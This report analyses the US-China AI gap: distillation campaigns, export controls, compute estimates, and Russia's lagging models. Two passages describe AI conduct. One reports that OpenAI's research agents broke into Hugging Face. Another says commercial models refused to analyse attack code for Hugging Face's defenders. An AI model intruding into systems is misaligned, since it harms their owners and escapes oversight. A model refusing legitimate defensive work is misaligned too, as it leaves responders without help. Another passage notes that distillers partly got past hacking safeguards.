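### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Split equally among the three companies, that would be 50 to 133 billion each, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. CNAS makes the same comparison but exaggerates in concluding that even one company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". The actual shares were far from equal. If all exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek and Moonshot together got 28 to 75 billion tokens.

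These amounts could still make a large difference to post-training. But pretraining takes trillions of tokens, so the campaigns Anthropic detected could have supplied only a small part of them. Undetected campaigns may have supplied more.

The timing also limits what Moonshot can have gained from Claude Fable 5, because it announced K3 only 37 days after the public got access to Fable. Fable's outputs could have improved the last stages of training, but Moonshot had probably finished most of the pretraining by then. Copying does not easily explain why K3 beat Fable at front-end coding, though Moonshot may have learned a lot from earlier Claude models.

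K3's uneven results are weak evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggests that the model is much worse at hacking than at ordinary coding because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a copier would get few examples. CNAS notes that Chinese models generally show a similar pattern, doing better in science and software than in abstract puzzles, but warns that developers who focused on commercially useful skills would get the same result. And if Z.ai distilled American models' hacking skills, as Anthropic alleges, the safeguards did not block everything.

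Compute figures give a rough upper limit. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14%, a ratio of 5.3. With efficiency rising fourfold a year, the lag formula gives log 5.3 / log 4 = 1.2 years, or about 14 months. The measured lag is four to eight months, so distillation, published methods, rented foreign chips and good engineering would together have to account for the other six to ten. National totals are a poor guide to how much compute one company uses for training, so the true figure could be quite different, but it would be wrong to credit the whole difference to distillation.

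The cleanest test of distillation's effect would be to train a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the base model, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are possible. O'Shei reports that OpenAI trained models on security and coding tasks and found that those given exact reasoning did better than those given summaries.

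The new defences offer another test of how much distillation has mattered. If it has been important and the defences work, Chinese models trained since October should fall further behind, especially in coding and tool use, which the campaigns targeted. If the lag stays the same, distillation probably mattered less than American companies believe. The result will be hard to interpret because the United States tightened its chip rules at about the same time.

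### American companies that build on Chinese models

Capabilities also flow from China to the United States. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, released the model Composer 2 with a report on its training. Developers then noticed the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the software's responses, and an Anysphere co-founder admitted that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anysphere said that about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into its own training.

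Anysphere started from the weights that Moonshot had published for Kimi K2.5 and trained them further. The Fudan centre presents this as an American company distilling a Chinese model, but distillation would have meant training on a sample of the model's answers. Starting from the weights gave Anysphere all of Kimi K2.5's abilities and saved it the cost of pretraining.

Anysphere is one of three companies in a congressional investigation of Chinese models, along with the home rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on China, found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. It also found no American open-weight model that was competitive at the same price. The committees want to limit federal use of Chinese models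 and argue that much of China's progress came from American models. If so, some American companies are using cheap Chinese models to get abilities that other American companies paid to develop.

This supply may not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

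Chinese weights have also been useful in an emergency. After OpenAI's research agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Commey recounts that the commercial models the team tried first refused to process the attack code because their safeguards mistook it for a hacking attempt. The team finished the analysis by running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

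### Whom withholding a model delays

A developer may keep its weights private in the hope of slowing dangerous users, but this also slows defenders like Hugging Face. Commey built a mathematical model of the trade-off with three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states; opportunistic attackers, who rely on whatever is easy to get; and defenders. The developer can keep its AI model behind a controlled service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

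If the developer withholds the model, the other groups look for substitutes, by building, stealing or distilling one or by downloading a foreign model. Adversaries find one at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If a model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps the slower group more. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders:

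- After one year of withholding, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute.
- Immediate publication would therefore raise adversaries' access by 39 percentage points and defenders' by 50.
- Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other source, would gain nearly 100 points.

Withholding weights favours sophisticated adversaries over defenders whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D, but this alone does not settle whether to publish. The full calculation adds up the benefits of wider access, subtracts the expected harm, discounts later years, and deducts a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights. If opportunistic misuse is severe, controlled access can still be best.

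Giving defenders a head start works only if they deploy the model before adversaries find a substitute. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, a typical defender with a one-year head start deploys in time about 70% of the time. If defenders are five times slower and adversaries about four times faster, the chance falls to 11%.

Commey compared the options under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones. In the model, each group searches independently, but in practice one theft or foreign release could supply everyone at once.

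The two rates that matter most, λ_S and λ_D, are unknown. UK AISI found that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. That lag doesn't measure either rate, because a state agency may steal a comparable model before an open-weight one appears, and a small hospital may need much longer to put one to use.

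## Chips, money and export controls

A company that copies a rival's methods or downloads its model weights still needs chips to do much with them, so access to compute limits how far one company can narrow the national gap. Developers need compute for experiments, training and serving users, and a shortage affects each differently.

### Three uses for chips

Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, and most fail. Suppose one idea in twenty works. A team that can run ten tests a month has a 40% chance of finding at least one good idea (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a team that can run 100 is almost certain to find one. For *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量*, Li (2026) interviewed researchers at several Chinese companies in November. One, at an independent developer, sometimes spent half a day arguing for one or two servers. Another, at a large technology company, had used over a thousand chips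 at peak times and thought that even ten times as many might be too few for large experiments. A third researcher had enough chips for current work.

A developer can usually find the chips for one big training run by taking them from everything else. The researcher at the independent developer thought the company could still train its next model this way, but a failure would delay everything because no second run would be going on in parallel.

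Slower chips also make each run longer. Zhang (2026), in *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？*, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 30–35% of its theoretical speed when post-training a model with a trillion weights, compared with 40–50% for Nvidia's H100. The Ascend's theoretical speed is also about a fifth lower than the H100's, so it does a little over half as much useful work in the same time. A job that takes 100 days on H100s would take about 175 on the same number of Ascends.

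A company that lacks the chips to serve its models loses customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3. DeepSeek began limiting free-form chat on its website and app on 15 November, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). The developer loses revenue that could have paid for its next model, though the national frontier doesn't fall. Serving also competes with research for the same chips. Tencent's president told investors that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer because both its owned and rented compute were limited, as Kong (2026) reports in *国产算力 涉过那条河*.

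### How much each country has

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's high-end AI compute | 74% | 14% | 5 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | $650 billion (four companies) | about $115 billion (three companies) | 6 |

The compute shares come from the Federal Reserve estimate in the previous section. If that estimate counts chips by the country they are in, it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026) reports a lower figure for China from Azhar and Petrovic, who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. They estimate that China's usable AI compute is one eighth of America's, and that more than half of China's is taken up by serving users.

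The investment figures come from Stanford's AI Index and greatly understate China's spending on AI. They count what investors put into AI companies, but not what companies spend from their own profits. They therefore leave out Alibaba's spending on Qwen and, presumably, the hedge fund money that started DeepSeek. They also leave out state money. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, mentions a new $138 billion national fund for venture capital, though AI is only one of its targets. American figures likewise exclude the large sums that companies spend from their own profits.

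Capital spending is a better guide to who is buying chips. The American total in the table is Chan's figure for planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Chinese total is a rough sum for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An industry expert told Kong that ByteDance would spend about 450 billion yuan this year, and Tencent spent 166 billion in the first nine months. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. The sum assumes seven yuan to the dollar, that Tencent keeps spending at the same rate, and that Alibaba spreads its investment evenly over the three years. It probably understates Chinese resources, because ByteDance rents 60–70% of its compute and rent is not capital spending. Even so, the American-to-Chinese ratio of about six fits the compute shares far better than a ratio of 23.

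Electricity is one resource China has in abundance. Chan reports that the country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers increasingly complain of an energy bottleneck.

### How the controls have changed

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, described one aim as strangling China's AI industry. But the rule covered a chip only if it was both fast at calculation and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold China a chip with slower connections, the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

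In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but is still good at running models for users. Some Chinese companies avoided importing chips. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

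BIS tightened the controls again in December 2024, extending them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip and supplies it with data. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

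Dropping the Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence. Such subsidiaries reportedly bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips (Tom's Hardware, *US closes loophole*, 2026) before BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying they needed one. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023.

Meanwhile Washington had relaxed its direct controls. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case reviews of applications to export the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Exporters had to confirm that the chips were not for military use, describe how they checked their customers, and disclose remote users in restricted countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. The government also charged a 25% tariff on each chip as it passed through the United States.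 Lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, interpreted the policy as an attempt to keep the American lead in compute while letting American companies sell to China. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, was less sure of the purpose, because Congress was trying to restrict remote access at the same time.

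Beijing was then reluctant to let the chips in. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

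Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips this year, and Azhar and Petrovic rate the chip as roughly level with the H100. Beijing is therefore keeping out nearly as much computing power as Huawei's best chip will add in a year.

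The latest rule took effect on 19 November and deals with rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries.
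- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of them.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American-owned customers.
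- BIS formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The limit still allows a lot of research, but it would make frontier training very slow. The example run in the first section, which took about 17 days on 10,000 chips, would take more than seven months on 760.

As of December 2026, Chinese companies have no new supply of licensed H200s and face a deadline on their rented chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had lobbied for H200 sales, resigned on 12 November and got the job back on 23 November. Li doubts that Huang's return will change American policy.

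### The case for the controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September for restricting chips and chipmaking equipment and for stopping smuggling and remote access. Zhang reports Amodei's view that such measures could widen the American lead considerably over the next three to five years. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. It has four premises:

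1. More compute produces better models.
2. China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own.
3. The United States can keep its chips away from Chinese companies.
4. The resulting delay is worth what it costs.

Chinese companies behave as if they need more compute. Tencent is closing some loss-making businesses to pay for more chips, according to Kong, which suggests that executives aren't just blaming chips to excuse weak research. Li found that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost over 20 million yuan in November, five times its price in January, and that buyers had trouble finding a steady supply even at that price. But progress doesn't depend only on compute. Moonshot reached the frontier ahead of Alibaba's own team with access to similar resources, and R1 came close to o1 on chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the controls.

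China's ability to replace American chips is harder to judge. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a very large model, entirely on Chinese chips. Z.ai uses a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips to serve users, and Zhang reports that the cluster handles all online traffic for GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Chan, Chinese chips had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023.

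The quantities are still small by American standards. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, plan about 1.25 million AI chips between them in 2026. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its latest quarter. Even at $50,000 per chip, including its share of the networking, that would be about two million chips in three months, most of them much faster than Huawei's. Chinese factories lack capacity because they cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They have to expose each layer several times with older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

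The chip shortage will probably ease. Chan reports that SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, and its domestic peers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years. DeepSeek expects a cluster of 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia to start operating in 2027 or 2028. Kong reports that Alibaba's chief executive told investors to expect two more years of shortage. The premise therefore looks sound until about 2028, but much less certain after that.

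Enforcement has been the weakest part of the case for export controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be around a million chips, or most of a year's planned production at Huawei and Cambricon. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that Megaspeed, an Asian data-centre company, bought $12 billion of Nvidia chips and may have sent some on to China. If The Information is right that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, the controls failed in the most important case.

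Prices suggest that enforcement still has some effect. Chinese buyers would not pay five times January's price if smugglers could bring in as many servers as they liked. But rising demand and Beijing's own limits on imports must also account for part of the increase, so American controls are not the only cause of the shortage.

Critics of the remote-access rule argue that "you cannot delete demand for compute, you can only relocate it", in the words of Gear Live. Chinese customers may move to data centres that use no American technology. For now, few good ones exist, because Chinese chipmakers cannot meet China's own demand.

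SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The larger worry is that the controls will help China build an industry that no longer needs American chips. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term by giving developers a reason to work with Huawei and Cambricon.

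This effect is real but easy to exaggerate. China was already aiming to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the main controls. When Washington offered H200s this year, Beijing turned most of them away. If China is determined to buy Chinese chips, lifting the controls would win back less of the market than Nvidia hopes, and keeping them does less harm than critics say. Whether the delay is worth even that harm depends on what a country can do with a lead of some months.

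### Did the controls make Chinese models efficient and open?

Many people think the hardware shortage caused by American controls also had an unintended effect, leading Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips and to publish their models' weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this in the behaviour of programmers and researchers.

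Their main test uses GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A programmer who wants to build on someone else's project can "fork" it, which means making a personal copy. Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks around four dates: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They proceeded in three steps:

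1. They compared the number of forks in the weeks around each date with the number in the week just before it.
2. They subtracted the American change from the Chinese one, to remove worldwide trends.
3. They repeated this for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted again, to remove anything that affected all Chinese programming.

Across the four dates, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in China and by 0.012 in the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. This difference was largest around the chip controls. Jin and colleagues also counted research papers through the end of 2025 and found that, after the 2022 controls, China gained on the United States in papers about compressing models, running them efficiently and similar subjects.

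The location data are a serious weakness. GitHub's records do not give a programmer's country, so the researchers assigned forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which the period assigned to China runs from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. That period also covers the whole European working day and the morning in New York.

Other events fall close to the chosen dates. The week before 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, so an increase afterwards may only reflect people returning to work. The third step should remove much of this holiday effect, but the figure of 0.131 comes from the second step. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and many Chinese programmers would have copied language-model projects then even without the controls.

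The paper counts have a different problem, which is that they measure the difference in the number of papers, and China's output of AI papers was growing faster in general. Suppose both countries publish 100 papers on efficiency out of 1,000, and China then doubles its output in every subject. It now publishes 100 more efficiency papers than the United States, even though efficiency is still a tenth of its output.

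Jin and colleagues claim only an association, which is all their evidence supports. That evidence covers people who copy code and write papers, not the executives who decide whether to publish a model's weights. Chinese policy had encouraged open collaboration since 2015, well before the controls. The companies also had commercial reasons to be open, such as earning credibility abroad.

The case for efficiency is stronger, because Chinese developers' technical choices suit a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's compressed attention saves memory, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to work with four-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit ones. Chan writes that efficiency is more central to Chinese research than to American, largely out of necessity. But Chan adds that Chinese startups have far less money than their American rivals. They would have had to economise even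 if Nvidia had been allowed to sell them any chip. American developers, who face no export controls, also use mixture of experts and low-precision numbers.

Export controls probably strengthened Chinese companies' existing tendency toward efficiency, though nobody has measured by how much. Efficiency does not give China a lasting advantage once its companies publish their methods, because an American developer can use the same methods on several times as many chips.

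### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

Azhar and Petrovic found that China was two to three years behind the United States in compute but only six to eight months behind in models. They attribute the difference to efficiency and estimate that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as standard scaling laws predict.

We can resolve much of the puzzle by separating chips from methods. Suppose China now has an eighth of America's compute, the same amount America had two years ago.

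1. American compute has then grown eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year.
2. Training methods also improve about 2.8-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume.
3. Together, these raise America's effective compute about eightfold a year (2.8 × 2.8).
4. If China has an eighth of the compute and equally good methods, it has an eighth of the effective compute. America was at that level one year ago.

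A two-year chip deficit thus becomes a one-year lag in models, even if Chinese developers have no special skill. They may have the compute that Americans had in 2024, but they use it with the methods of 2026. With a three-year chip deficit, the same calculation gives a lag of a little over 14 months.

The measured lag is even shorter, four to eight months. The next table shows how much more efficiently Chinese developers would have to use their compute to explain a lag that short.

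| Lag in models | America's advantage in effective compute | Extra factor China needs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 1 |
| 8 months | 4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |

A factor of two to four is much easier to explain than one of four to seven. Distillation, good engineering and any rented or smuggled chips left out of the one-eighth estimate could together account for the smaller factor.

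The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the effect of successful controls. Suppose American compute keeps growing 2.8-fold a year while the controls hold Chinese growth to twofold. America's compute advantage would rise from 8-fold to about 11-fold after one year and 16-fold after two. The lag would grow from 12 months to 14 and then 16. An extra two months a year would be hard to detect in existing measurements, since the release of Kimi K2.6 moved Epoch AI's figure by more than three months in a single day.

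## Russia's position

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best American models by using efficient methods and renting foreign chips. Russian companies have far fewer chips of any kind, and most of their language models start from the weights of Chinese models. The main exception is GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sberbank.

### Sberbank and Yandex

Sberbank released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. The model has 708 billion weights, about 41 billion of them active for each token (Antipov, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, 2026). Sberbank planned to pretrain it on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated as 6 × active weights × tokens, and would keep 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for nearly five months. Experts cited in Vedomosti's *«Сбер»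 представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) put the development cost at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–75 million.

Yandex took a cheaper approach and started from an existing model. Its documentation, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), says that the company trained its Alice AI model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The article also describes tests by the exile newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe that traced other Russian models to Qwen.

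| Model | Developer | Weights | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 4 | Sberbank | 708 billion | Sberbank's own pretraining |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sberbank | 432 billion | Sberbank's own pretraining |
| Alice AI | Yandex | 235 billion | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | 32 billion | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS, a phone operator | 32 billion | Qwen-2.5-32B |

The only detailed results for GigaChat 4 come from Sberbank. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 71%, level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and ahead of DeepSeek 4.1 at 62%. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 24%, against 43% for DeepSeek 4.1. It did best in Russian conversation, with 86 points to 82 for Qwen 3.5 and 73 for GLM-5.3, according to the bank's press release, which ПАИ's *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026) reproduces. Sberbank compared GigaChat 4 only with open-weight models. It left out Kimi K3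 and used Qwen 3.5, although Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July.

Sberbank's benchmark scores also change a lot with the set-up. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* scores 13% on Terminal-Bench 2 in its model card but 30% in the November report. The higher score may belong to the reasoning version, which Sberbank released in September as an answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini (Dexter, 2026, *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini*).

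### How far behind

Epoch AI, CAISI and UK AISI have measured how far Chinese models lag, but no independent tester has published a comparable measurement for Russian models. Most estimates of Russia's lag come from Sberbank or from people who have left Russia.

In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, said the United States and China were six to nine months ahead of Russia. Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* also reports his claim that the new GigaChat Ultra Preview was on par with "ChatGPT 5.0". The two claims are inconsistent because OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, so a model that equalled it in November would have been only about three months behind.

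Sberbank's later figures make parity with GPT-5 very doubtful. In the model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, the previous flagship, 3.1 Ultra, which came after the preview, averaged 46 points over 15 tests, while DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 61. V3.2 is itself below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

The same card allows a rough estimate of Russia's lag in July 2026, when Sberbank released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026)):

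1. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 points, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2 with 61.0.
2. DeepSeek had released V3.2 seven months earlier, when it was the best Chinese model on Epoch's index.
3. V3.2 was then 7.5 months behind the best American model.
4. Russia was therefore about seven months behind China and 15 months behind the United States.

The true lag was probably longer. Sberbank chose the tests, several of which are in Russian, and GigaChat scored less than half of what V3.2 did on Terminal-Bench. The card also compares GigaChat with the instruct version of V3.2, which is probably weaker than the version Epoch scored.

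GigaChat 4 has presumably shortened the lag, but nobody can yet say by how much. If Sberbank's numbers are right, it is level with a three-month-old Chinese model at command-line work and much further behind in academic knowledge. These results do not support the claim, made in October by Dmitry Solntsev, the head of Sberbank's Siberian division, that GigaChat was one month behind the latest DeepSeek model. Век's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026) reports that he also said the gap had started at a year.

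Outside assessments have been less favorable. In *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, Dubow (2025) noted that GigaChat MAX, from November 2024, had only reached a score that American models had achieved over a year before. A year later, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, where users vote on answers, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Georgi Kantchev, republished by To Vima. A Russian company ought to do better in its own language. The article also says Russia placed 28th of 36 countries in a Stanford ranking, but that ranking measures the whole AI ecosystem and doesn't show how far Russia's best model lags.

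Developers who know the Russian industry mostly agree with the outsiders. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a textbook on machine-learning systems, put Russia "about a generation and a half" behind, according to Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who left the country in 2022, told the Journal that Russia was "years behind" and could not catch up. As an emigrant, Podorozhnyy may judge the industry harshly, but Vedyakhin also expected the gap to grow.

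### Why Russia is behind

The shortage of chips is probably the largest cause. In 2022 the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, including some foreign chips made with American equipment or designs. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan added their own bans. The Journal's analysis of UN trade data found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. Grey-market sellers then made up some of the loss, but bne IntelliNews cites a Novaya Gazeta report that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Fifty servers with eight chips each, for example, would supply only 400 chips. Nvidia can now tell from network delays which country a chip is in, and can block chips in Russia.

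Russian businesses are using more AI. Their use of cloud GPUs grew sixfold in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). However, the most common GPU was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card that can run small models for customer service or fraud detection but is poorly suited to training large ones.

Russia cannot soon replace these chips with its own. The Russian designer Baikal expects to launch AI accelerators around 2029 or 2030, and the design already lags behind Nvidia's current products. Russian manufacturers hope to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while American chipmakers are moving to 2 nanometres. Chinese chips are the obvious substitute. In May, Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, discussed buying some, and VTB, another state bank, has begun a pilot with Chinese graphics processors, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign”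 AI on Chinese Chips*. But China's own developers do not have enough of these chips, and Russian buyers may wait years.

Russia also lacks money. All Russian companies together have $1.5–2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. The four largest American technology companies' capital spending is about 300 times as much, though not all of it goes on AI. Solntsev describes Russian investment as tens of times lower, which is fair for China but greatly understates the gap with the United States. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, too little to make up the difference.

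Borrowing is expensive because the Bank of Russia kept its main interest rate at 21% from October 2024 to June 2025. A company that borrows $100 million for servers at that rate pays $21 million a year in interest, compared with $5 million at 5%, and the servers will be out of date within a few years.

Even a Russian company with money and chips may be unable to get electricity. Utilities around Moscow, where most Russian AI developers work, are refusing to connect new data centres. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2–1.7 gigawatts, about as much as xAI's campus near Memphis.

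Russia has lost many of the people who could get more out of scarce hardware to emigration. Officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, a founder who now lives in Prague, estimates that 70–80% of the most talented AI workers have gone. Her estimate is one person's impression, but Mironenko also heard of senior people from Yandex's language-model team who moved abroad, some of them to OpenAI.

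Censorship makes Russian chatbots less useful. They cannot discuss the war in Ukraine or criticism of Putin, and Mironenko reports that Sberbank's filter was strict enough to make GigaChat unusable. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes tests in which both GigaChat and YandexGPT avoided political questions. However, censorship explains little of the gap in coding or mathematics, since Chinese developers also work under it.

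The economist Aleksei Kiselev argues that Russian founders do well abroad because neither courts nor political competition protects a successful business in Russia. His best example is Nebius, which Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands and which sells computing power to Microsoft. Kiselev also claims that any regime in which a small circle holds all the power will stagnate technologically, but China is a clear counterexample. His narrower argument about property rights is more convincing and helps to explain why so many founders left.

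### Could one company do what DeepSeek did?

In principle, one excellent company is enough to advance a country's best AI models. Russia already relies on a single company, because GigaChat is the only major Russian model not built on foreign weights.

Sberbank can manage a training run as large as the one that made DeepSeek famous. By the estimate above, GigaChat 4 needed about 3.4 million hours of H100 time, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours for its base model. But DeepSeek did this in 2024, and the leading developers have advanced since then. Sberbank also has to find chips for running experiments before training and serving the model afterwards.

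Russia has fewer new ideas of its own to offer, though it has some. GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method for reading only the most relevant parts of a long text. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra combined DeepSeek's compressed attention with another design, and Sberbank says the result uses about a quarter as much memory per token as its previous model. This is respectable engineering, the kind Gateway House, an Indian think tank, means when it argues that sanctions bring self-reliance.

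The larger difference is that China has other companies able to advance its best models when one slows. When DeepSeek slowed, Alibaba and Moonshot did so. If Sberbank slowed, Russia's next developer in line would be one that builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. Foreign interest in Sberbank's models is also slight. The Hugging Face page for the standard version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra shows 1,308 downloads in a month.

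A surprisingly good release from a Russian company could still shorten Russia's lag, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shortened China's by about three and a half months. Russia would need several such releases in a row to draw level with China, and it lacks the spare chips, the money and the second strong developer that would make that likely.

### Building on Chinese weights

Yandex says in its documentation that training a model from Qwen's weights takes "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random ones. That is a good reason for a company short of chips to do it. Anysphere did the same with Kimi K2.5 in the United States, where chips are much easier to get.

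Further training a foreign model does not narrow Russia's gap if a country's frontier includes only models that its own developers pretrained. But it gives Russian customers a much better model than Yandex could have pretrained with the same hardware, and Yandex's engineers learn something from the training.

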